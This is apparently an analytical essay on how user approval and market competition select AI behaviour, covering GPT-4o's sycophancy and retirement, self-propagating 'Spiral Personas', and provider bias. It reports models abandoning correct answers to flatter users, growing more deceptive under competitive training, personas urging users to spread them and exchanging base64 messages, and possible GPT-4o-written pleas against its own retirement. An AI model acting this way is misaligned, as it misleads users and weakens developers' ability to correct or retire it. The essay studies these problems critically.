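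OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch because of a model's behaviour, even when product tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Its list of changes did not include dropping thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

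### Does the rollback show that people are in control?

The GPT-4o case is reassuring for anyone who shares Boudry's view of AI as a domesticated species. A company bred an undesirable trait, flattery, into HH by mistake. The flattery may have won HH a product test, but the company noticed the problem and withdrew HH in less than a week.

HH was unusually easy to catch, however, because its flattery was so exaggerated that people made fun of it. A version that flattered people a little less might have won the same product test without provoking many complaints.

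The version OpenAI restored, known as GG and dating from late March, supports this suspicion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further, because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery, but the default model for hundreds of millions of people was still sycophantic.

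GG's sycophancy may have survived as a side effect, since OpenAI kept GG for its other abilities. The reason it survived made little difference to the people who used it. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. With so many users, some crises would have happened anyway, so we can't tell from this count how many the chatbot caused or made worse.

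Boudry could reply that correction continued in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which validated people less and was better at detecting mental health problems. But OpenAI was still under pressure to attract users. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

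People made every decision in this case, so in that sense they were in control. They removed flattery quickly when the public noticed it and more slowly when it had come to seem normal. If this is typical, selection by approval may keep models about as sycophantic as they can be without provoking complaints, rather than making them ever more sycophantic. In that case, better tests would lower that level.

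### How sycophantic are current models?

Recent models show little sycophancy on short tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a small set of simple probes, and 22 of 24 results showed no sycophancy. The researchers concluded that such probes had become too easy for leading models.

The results are very different in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is wrong and never gives in. It argued with each chatbot for up to 25 turns and adapted its arguments to the chatbot's replies. Some conversations began with a question that assumed a false claim, and others with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each chatbot failed, in most cases by giving up a correct position and asserting the user's false claim or stereotype.

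| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which the chatbot did not state the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own. Few real people would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights work, so the higher figures describe behaviour under extreme pressure.

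Tang and colleagues read the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. In 50 to 89 per cent of the failures they analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the reply gave in, so ignorance does not explain most of the failures. In one example, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. One would expect this if training had rewarded agreement even when the model had the right answer, but it does not show that the reward came from users.

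Sycophancy may also be several traits rather than one. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven leading models to judge 240 short moral stories and then pushed back in different ways. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback, but the difference was less than five points when the user only expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13 points after an opposing opinion and 22 after mild doubt. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts.

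How easily a model was swayed by a user's stated opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it was swayed by a user's doubt. A developer could therefore reduce one form of sycophancy without reducing the other. Anyone who applies the Price equation to sycophancy also has to specify which form they are measuring.

Information about the user can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that a profile of the user, placed just before the question, increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In the simulations with gameable users, the chatbot used such information to identify the users it could exploit.

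Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models and reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. Sycophancy rose a little and then fell back to about its earlier level, so the scores don't suggest that either selection for approval or developers' corrections were steadily winning. We can't tell from the scores alone whether users' approval caused the rise or whether Google set out to reverse it.

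## Personas that users spread, and models that users fight to keep

In 2025, some users did far more for a chatbot than rate its answers or come back the next day. Some copied text that called up a particular persona, posted it for strangers and pasted it into other companies' models. Others campaigned to stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o. If a chatbot's own behaviour led people to do these things, that behaviour would resemble host manipulation more closely than behaviour that only brings users back more often.

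### Lopez's account of Spiral Personas

Adele Lopez had read reports of people becoming psychotic while using chatbots, and wanted to know what the chatbots were doing in those conversations. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded cases by hand. Psychosis was uncommon. More often, a user was posting on behalf of a persona that claimed to be self-aware and wrote constantly about "the Spiral", a vague symbol of consciousness, unity and growth. Lopez called these Spiral Personas.

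Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025 and only a few until April, when the number jumped. In a typical case, someone reported in April that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May, that person introduced the persona on Reddit, in posts that the chatbot had mostly written and that carried a joint signature. Users called the pair of user and persona a "dyad". A project followed in June, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. By July, some users no longer wrote anything themselves and pasted replies back and forth so that two personas could converse. Posting declined in August. The timing varied a lot between cases, and Lopez chose this order partly to make the story easier to follow.

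Some projects spread the personas directly, through what Lopez calls seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a Spiral Persona in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. A spore is a fuller record of a particular persona, which lets a user re-create it later or in another company's model. Most people made spores for their own use, but some published them.

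One commenter on the post had condensed a persona into a short text and used it to re-create the persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that write out their reasoning before answering tended to drop the persona. From April to late June of 2025, the commenter had eaten little, hardly slept and felt invincible, and later accepted that much of this matched the symptoms of mania.

Lopez thinks most Spiral Personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, including users' inflated sense of their own importance. Other cases looked harmless, and Lopez believes some personas may have prevented a suicide.

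### How much of this was copying?

Similar personas might appear in many conversations because users copied them from one another, or because one model kept producing them. A persona has descendants only if people copy it.

A disease that passes only from person to person dies out unless each case causes at least one new case on average. Lopez's follow-up article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), reports that users began projects in about 30 per cent of cases. If only those users spread the persona, each project would have to lead to Spiral Personas for more than three new users, on average, to keep the number of cases steady. Lopez did not measure how many people each project recruited, and some projects, such as campaigns for AI rights, may have recruited nobody.

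The evidence on how cases began is mixed. In the few conversations that Lopez could read, the user had often started with a seed, but in the follow-up Lopez says that the persona usually seemed to appear spontaneously. GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases. Other models could keep a Spiral Persona going, but almost only GPT-4o produced one without prompting. The persona may therefore have spread less by passing from user to user than by arising separately in many users' conversations with the same model.

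The timing also suggests that GPT-4o was a common source. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March 2025, because the jump in cases came within days of it and well before the more notorious update of late April. Users also partly credited a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral. Seeds still worked on other models, so losing GPT-4o should have mattered less if copying alone could sustain the personas. But paying users got GPT-4o back within days, so some people may have stopped posting because they lost interest.

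Personas can also resemble each other without one being a copy of the other. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical essay, points out that language models are trained on much of the same text, and that users had already posted the personas' writing where anyone could reuse it. The essay proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the Spiral texts posted since April 2025 and one without, then asking both neutral questions about what happens between conversations. Comparing their answers would show how much of the personas' shared vocabulary comes from those texts.

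The sample has serious limits. By September 2025, Lopez had recorded 115 cases, all chosen and judged by one person, with no interviews or comparison group. Everyone in them had posted in public, so the sample probably exaggerates how often people with such a persona publicise it. Lopez guesses that between 2,000 and tens of thousands of people are affected in total. One commenter replied that if affected people post no more than anyone else, the total could exceed a million. If the persona makes people post, a few thousand is more plausible. About 30 per cent of the accounts were new, perhaps because the persona had led people to start posting, but some of their owners may have had older accounts.

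### Parasitism or misguided altruism?

The commenter nostalgebraist objected to the word "parasite", and argued that users who believed they had met a sentient being in a desperate situation would naturally post strange texts on its behalf. If that belief was false, the right description would be misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them print more copies, without ever mentioning what Christians believe.

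Lopez replied that the users' motives don't affect whether the persona is parasitic, since an ant infected with a fungus might be delighted to pass it on. Lopez also doubted that altruism was the whole explanation, because the chatbots had encouraged many users to feel specially chosen.

Lopez is right that users can be manipulated even when they take part willingly. But the objection is relevant to one of the four tests, whether users lose out. Someone who spends a few enjoyable evenings on a persona's manifesto may lose nothing that matters to them, but someone who spends months defending a being that doesn't exist, because a chatbot told them it did, has lost a good deal of time to a false belief. The post doesn't show how common each kind of case was, because Lopez avoided analysing individual users' beliefs, partly to protect their privacy.

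Users' beliefs may also explain why some personas spread and others don't. If people help a persona because they think it suffers, then personas that claim to suffer should get more help, whether or not the claim is true. Another commenter made roughly this prediction and said the details of the beliefs could therefore be left out. Nostalgebraist answered that the prediction depends on how people respond to claims of suffering. That seems correct. Researchers could test this response by posting two seeds that differ only in whether the persona says it suffers, then counting how often people reuse each one.

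### Why a friendly persona can belong to a harmful pattern

*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) explores what would follow if the comparison with parasites were right. Douglas had three parasitologists read the argument, and they found it broadly sensible. Douglas argues that the replicator, the thing that gets copied, is a pattern of information that can exist in a model's text and in a person's head, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Like a virus, the pattern cannot move or act without a host.

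On this view, a persona's character is a poor guide to how the pattern behind it spreads. Suppose two personas are equally kind, but one asks its user to keep their conversations private and the other asks its user to help more personas awaken. The second will produce more copies. Neither persona needs to deceive anyone, and the pattern behind the second could spread while doing its users great harm. Douglas adds that selection might even favour personas that seem to suffer, or really do, because suffering attracts help.

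Douglas mentions that prions may be a better comparison than viruses. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold too. It passes on very little information, because those proteins could already take that shape. If a seed works the same way, it sets off something the model was already inclined to do, and most of the persona's traits come from the model. Heredity would then be weak, so small improvements in a seed would have little chance to accumulate. A researcher could test this by using different seeds on the same model and checking whether the personas differ in ways that match their seeds and carry over to the next round of copying.

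### Harm and transmission

In biology, virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but if it kills or disables the host too soon, it has less time to spread. Selection therefore tends to favour a level of harm that depends on how the parasite spreads between hosts.

For example, suppose one persona gets its user to post two seeds a week for a year, about 100 in total. A more demanding persona gets its user to post ten a week, but the user breaks down after a month and has posted only about 40. If every seed has the same chance of working, the milder persona spreads further. The more demanding persona would spread further if its user had uploaded 500 pages of text in that month, because the text would stay online whatever happened to the user.

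Douglas applies this reasoning to four routes by which a pattern might persist or spread.

| Route | Counterpart in biology | What limits the harm to users | Harm that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting relationships | Direct transmission through close contact | The user has to keep coming back | Low, sometimes close to mutual benefit |
| Online evangelism | Transmission by a carrier, or vector | The user has to be well enough to post and to persuade others | Higher |
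| Training data | Transmission through the environment | Very little, once the text is online | Potentially the highest |
| AI to AI | Direct transmission between AIs | Nothing, if no person has to pass on the messages | Unclear |

The first route fits the biology least well. A germ that spreads by close contact reaches new hosts, but a persona that stays with one user for a year has only persisted. Each new conversation could count as a generation, but the persona would still have to reach other people to become more common among them. A persona could also keep its user for a long time and still do harm. Douglas warns of personas that demand as much devotion as a person can give while still functioning.

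According to Douglas, people may not listen to an evangelist who is visibly unwell, but a dramatic breakdown also attracts attention.

A pattern that spreads through training data can do great harm, but the harm helps it spread only if it comes with more text, or with text that has more effect on the next model. Spreading this way is also slow, because a generation lasts until a developer trains a new model. Many of the manifestos that Lopez collected were openly meant to influence future models, but neither Lopez nor Douglas shows that any of them did.

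The last route had barely begun in Lopez's cases. Some personas exchanged messages in base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits that people can't read at a glance. Users pasted these messages from one chatbot to another, presumably without knowing what was in them, so the pattern still depended on people who were able and willing to keep pasting.

### Have Douglas's predictions come true?

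Douglas's clearest prediction is that distinct strains should appear within about a year. Some would specialise in long relationships and others in rapid posting, and they might suit different websites or kinds of people. Douglas wrote that if Spiral Personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Individual personas that spread by several routes at once would also count against the comparison with parasites.

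It is now late 2026, but no survey from these months is available to test this prediction. Lopez's follow-up, from March 2026, is too early, and it mostly describes the 2025 cases without sorting them by how they spread. The first survey included some personas that opposed Spiralism, but Lopez thought they were just reflecting their users' opinions. Variety that comes from users would not show that strains had formed.

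Even a uniform result would be hard to interpret, because a lack of strains could reflect either weak selection or too few generations. Douglas reasonably warns that strains may take longer to appear if few people are affected and each generation takes days or weeks. A useful survey would therefore have to estimate how many rounds of copying had taken place.

Douglas made three other predictions:

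- Features that help a persona spread, such as asking for continuity or for AI rights, should last longer than decorative ones, such as spirals and alchemical symbols.
- If companies suppress Spiral Personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
- Very mild and very harmful cases should become more common, with fewer in between.

The coded messages of 2025 don't support the prediction about suppression, because Lopez's examples don't show that such messages became more common after a company began blocking readable ones. The prediction about harm would be the hardest to check, because people with a mild, private persona have little reason to post about it. A survey of public posts could miss nearly all of them.

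Douglas also lists ways the comparison may fail. People can mix parts of different personas freely, which could prevent stable strains from forming. Developers replace the underlying models every few months, so a pattern that depends on one model can disappear along with it. The most important model for Spiral Personas was GPT-4o, which OpenAI first withdrew in August 2025.

### How GPT-4o went, came back and went again

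According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users the same day. Many complained during an online question session with Sam Altman, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying subscribers. Altman said the company would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

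Users soon also complained that ChatGPT was overriding their choice of model. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch from GPT-4o to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said newer models had since improved in style and warmth, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Campaigners replied that the figure was misleading, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and the system often switched subscribers to another model.

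The second campaign was larger than the first but did not prevent the model's retirement. In Wu's data, posts peaked in February, around the time of the retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists one short extension, until 3 April, for business and education customers' custom chatbots.

Software developers can still use two dated versions of the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut those versions down on 14 January 2027.

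The campaign has also continued since OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported 23,930 signatures on the main petition in October 2026, roughly one for every 20,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in the spring of 2025. A separate petition for OpenAI to release the model's weights had only 472. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters two weeks after the retirement. Over time the demands have shrunk from restoring the model, to releasing its weights, to not deleting them. Keeping the weights would preserve the model but not spread it, since nobody outside OpenAI could run it.

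### Why people wanted it back

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some did both. One business owner, for example, called the model a creative partner and described losing it without notice as a huge blow.

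Some people were also angry about how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights or consent (28 per cent against 15 per cent), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language about coercion, 52 per cent mentioned rights. This is a small group, and the comparison can't show that the loss of choice caused the protest, but it does suggest that some people would have objected to the forced removal of any tool they relied on.

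Wu's later study covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give up to two reasons. The figures are provisional because GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and Wu has so far published checks only of how it classified the reasons, on a sample of 200.

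Both studies describe the people who used the campaign's hashtag, and in Lai's study only 381 accounts wrote all the posts. Neither shows how many users felt the same way, or how many were glad to see GPT-4o go. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects Japanese and English comments that show how much the complaints varied. One person had cried all morning over a lost friend, while another wanted the old model back because the new one reasoned badly.

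The attachment was often to GPT-4o in particular. One user in Lai's study wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and few people in the study talked of moving to another company's chatbot. The parasite equations would favour this kind of loyalty, because rivals can't benefit from it. But *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that users exchanged ways to move a companion to a new model. Some succeeded, while others thought that a transfer to GPT-5 would be almost impossible. When a transfer succeeded, the persona could outlive the model, much as it can with a spore.

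Grief does not prove manipulation either, because people can also grieve for something that did them good. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that the most intense grief went with a strong tendency to see the companion as human. Users also campaign to keep ordinary features. When OpenAI announced the end of an older ChatGPT voice feature in November 2026, users started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), citing practical reasons such as work and accessibility.

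### Did GPT-4o's own traits keep it running?

In August 2025, users' protests brought back GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already removed for most people. OpenAI said it restored the model because of what subscribers told it. This links users' reactions to deployment more directly than anything in the experiments on sycophantic replies. But the protests gave paying users only about six more months with GPT-4o, and did not restore it as the default for everyone else.

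GPT-4o's character was one cause of the protests, since users repeatedly mentioned its warmth and conversational style in their posts, as did OpenAI in its explanation. A colder model with the same abilities would probably have had fewer defenders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune on the second revolt, also includes the newer model's colder personality among the reasons for it. But warmth can be part of what makes a chatbot useful. Only a comparison like the one between tactful and flattering chatbots could show whether GPT-4o gained support by misleading people.

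Another possibility is that GPT-4o encouraged people to campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote of receiving many private messages, clearly written by GPT-4o, that asked for its return. But people use chatbots to write all kinds of messages, and someone who had already decided to complain might well ask their favourite one for help. Records of the conversations could show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a campaign. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o was lucky to gain so many defenders, but later came to doubt that it was luck.

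Training and product tests that rewarded users' approval may have made GPT-4o warmer and more flattering, and the protests at its withdrawal would then be a side effect of those traits. This explanation doesn't require the model to have planned anything. OpenAI can't have selected GPT-4o for its ability to provoke protests, because it discovered how strongly users would defend the model only after withdrawing it. But if developers began to keep models because their users protest, selection would favor whatever makes people protest.

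The failure of the second campaign suggests that this advantage would be unreliable. Users protested more in February 2026 than in August 2025, but OpenAI retired the model anyway. By then it had few daily users, and the newer models offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families and others who blamed GPT-4o for harm, as QbitAI notes, but the company did not give these as a reason for retiring it.

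GPT-4o may have had a more lasting effect through its successors. OpenAI says feedback from the people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait can therefore pass to later models through a company's product goals, even after users fail to save the model they liked. If only the warmth passed on, users may have gained from it. Testing whether the flattery also passed on would require giving the old and new models the same mistaken claims and comparing how often each agrees.

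## Competition between developers, and AI that recommends AI

Competition between OpenAI and other companies adds a second level of selection. When people choose one developer's chatbot over another's, the chosen developer gets more revenue and conversation data, and investors become more willing to pay for its chips. It can then train larger successors or train them more often, while a developer that loses customers may have to stop. Market selection is the growth of some models and developers relative to others because of customers' and investors' choices.

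Market selection can happen even if nobody trains or tests for users' approval. Suppose two companies pick their training recipes for technical reasons, and one recipe happens to produce a more flattering chatbot. If flattery wins customers, that company grows faster, and more of the next generation of models comes from its recipe. Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI relies on this kind of selection.

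The market alone may be slow, though. Suppose two developers start with equal revenue, and flattery lets one grow by 22 per cent a year while the other grows by 20 per cent. After ten years, the faster-growing developer has only about 54 per cent of their combined revenue. A single training run can change a model much more than that. Competition probably works faster through imitation, when managers see which products sell and change their own to match.

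### When would the market reward manipulation?

Market selection favours manipulation only if customers respond to it, they don't notice it, and the harm it does them doesn't later make them leave.

The evidence on whether customers respond to sycophancy is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a critical one and were more willing to return to it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one and found the opposite.

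In one experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a version instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. The ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was already sycophantic and gave 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it.

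Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower for usefulness (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and enjoyment (by 0.03). They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, although that difference could be due to chance. They did prefer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, without knowing which they were using.

Both experiments could be right if people like validation only up to a point. Selection would then increase validation to the level people like best and no further. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have reached that level. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had not clearly risen since 2024. To test whether the market keeps sycophancy at its current level, an experiment would also have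 to offer people a less sycophantic version.

People in the experiment were better off with the ordinary chatbot than with none. It made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and it moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had expected it to drive them further apart. The more sycophantic version did not clearly move people closer together or further apart, so sycophancy weakened the moderating effect of the advice. These were mostly impersonal decisions, and the researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity or pride is at stake.

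Customers are probably more likely to notice manipulation when it is strong. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is from its replies. They soon recognize a very sycophantic chatbot and discount what it tells them. This would give milder flattery an advantage. Similarly, OpenAI's users complained about the most exaggerated version of GPT-4o but put up with its predecessor.

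A formula in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) shows what happens when users can't see the problem. It gives the probability that someone uses a model as

P = exp(−γ(1 − s)d²)

Here d is the distance between the user's values and the model's estimate of them, γ is how strongly a mismatch discourages use, and s is sycophancy, from 0 to just under 1. If γd² is 2, the probability of use is 14 per cent with no sycophancy, 37 per cent when s is 0.5 and 82 per cent when s is 0.9. The model serves the user equally badly in all three cases. The formula assumes that sycophancy hides the mismatch, so it can't be used to test whether real sycophancy does.

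Customers who later leave over bad advice can cancel the gain from flattery. Suppose flattery raises a chatbot's customers from 100 to 108, but a fifth of them eventually get advice bad enough that they would leave if they knew the chatbot was to blame. The company ends up with fewer than 100 customers if more than about 37 per cent of that fifth realise the chatbot was to blame. A group of programmers would be more likely to exceed that share than a group of people who asked for advice about a marriage.

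Some people who notice sycophancy don't object to it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users who wanted accuracy said that reflexive agreement made the chatbot less credible as an analytical tool, while others valued the validation as a kind of therapy. Sycophancy could therefore lose a developer some customers and help it keep others.

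### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a model to beat a competitor affects its honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, who explained their reactions and chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to produce messages like the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

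The table gives the results for the second version. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50 per cent means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
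| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

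The study's best-known figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14 per cent rise was from 2.3 to 2.6 misleading pitches in every hundred, and the sales were choices made by simulated shoppers.

It's also unclear how much the false claims helped. Under the simpler version of the training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, the largest rise in the sales task, but its win rate stayed close to 50 per cent. In the social media task, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. Some of the dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of learning a more vivid style, which makes invented details more likely.

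A simulated audience can show that rewarding a model for winning may make it less truthful even when nobody asks for lies, but not how real customers would respond over time. All 20 characters ran on one model and may have shared its tastes. They saw only the messages, so they couldn't check the claims or return a product, such as a watch case, that didn't match them. The simulation therefore left out most of the detection and punishment that might protect people in a real market.

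El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants compared sales pitches written by Llama before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. This makes the simulation more credible as a guide to first impressions, although the participants didn't actually buy anything either.

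The sales pitch also misleads a shop's customers, while the shop chooses the model. The shop, which is the model's host here, gains sales, and its customers bear the loss. This is a serious harm, but it is not host manipulation, because the model is useful to its host. When the product on sale is the chatbot itself, the misled customer is also the one who chooses the model.

### Choosing models by public vote

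Leaderboards come closer to that situation because the audience's votes affect a model's reputation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare pairs of answers and vote on them. Developers advertise high rankings on the site, and buyers can use the rankings to decide what to try.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on the Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. The study found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. Even limited extra data could improve a model's results by up to 112 per cent on a test of similar questions. The study concludes that developers were fitting their models to the Arena rather than improving the models' general quality.

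Picking the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each got a score with a random error of about 10 points, the luckiest model's score would be about 20 points too high. But if the versions really differ, picking the highest-scoring one selects for whatever the voters like.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters sometimes reward unwarranted agreement, so choosing versions by their votes could favour sycophancy. The leaderboard study compares scores and access to data but doesn't report what made the winning versions popular, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

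### Language models that recommend AI

A model could also spread AI more directly by advising people to use it, invest in it or build careers on it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for a bias toward such advice.

They first asked 100 questions such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", none of which mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study or businesses to start, but in only 41 per cent of the lists about investments. These answers may be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI should appear. Asking for the "top" options "right now" also encourages fashionable answers.

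The other two experiments compared the models' estimates with official records. The models estimated salaries for 2,004 American jobs from details such as title, occupation and location. They overestimated salaries by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for closely matched non-AI jobs. The researchers then swapped only the job titles within matched pairs. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more.

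The third experiment compared AI degree programmes with other computing programmes, to test whether a general bias towards technology might explain this result. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates each programme awarded in a year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28 per cent higher for AI programmes. All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree experiments.

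This is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show that the bias gets more AI deployed. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't test whether anyone acts on the advice. Even if people did, the effect would be indirect, because someone who studies AI on a chatbot's advice may build models for any company, or may never build one.

The bias would also help every developer at once, so the free-rider problem applies, and there is little reason to expect market selection to favour it. The researchers suggest other causes: models learn from text full of excitement about AI, developers tell them they are AI assistants, and raters may prefer ambitious-sounding answers. If raters do, training on their approval could strengthen the bias even though the bias gives no model an advantage over another.

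Language models also favour text written by language models, according to a 2025 PNAS paper by Walter Laurito and others that Trabelsi and colleagues cite. Suppose a company's purchasing agent is an AI that reads suppliers' product descriptions. Suppliers who had an AI write theirs would win more orders, and the rest would have a reason to start using one. This could happen even if no person liked the AI's writing.

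Whether this helps one lineage depends on whose writing the agent favors. If it favors AI text in general, suppliers can use any chatbot to write their copy. But if it favors text from its own model most, suppliers have a reason to use that model, and each new agent built on it strengthens that reason. This second bias would give the model's lineage an advantage over rivals.

### Do coding models choose their own developer's services?

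Software gives the clearest test of favouritism towards one company, because a program that needs storage or translation has to name a particular supplier. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming task that several companies' services could do equally well in principle. They compared ten models from companies tied to such services against three from developers without such ties (DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI), counting OpenAI's models as tied to Microsoft's services because the two companies are partners.

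The comparison group matters because some services are popular with every model. If Google's model chose a Google service 60 per cent of the time and the independent models chose it 50 per cent of the time, the bias would be 10 percentage points.

Six of the ten models showed a clear bias when they wrote a single piece of code. The bias was usually larger when a model worked as an agent to build a ten-file project.

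| Model | Company whose services it might favour | Bias in single pieces of code | Bias when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
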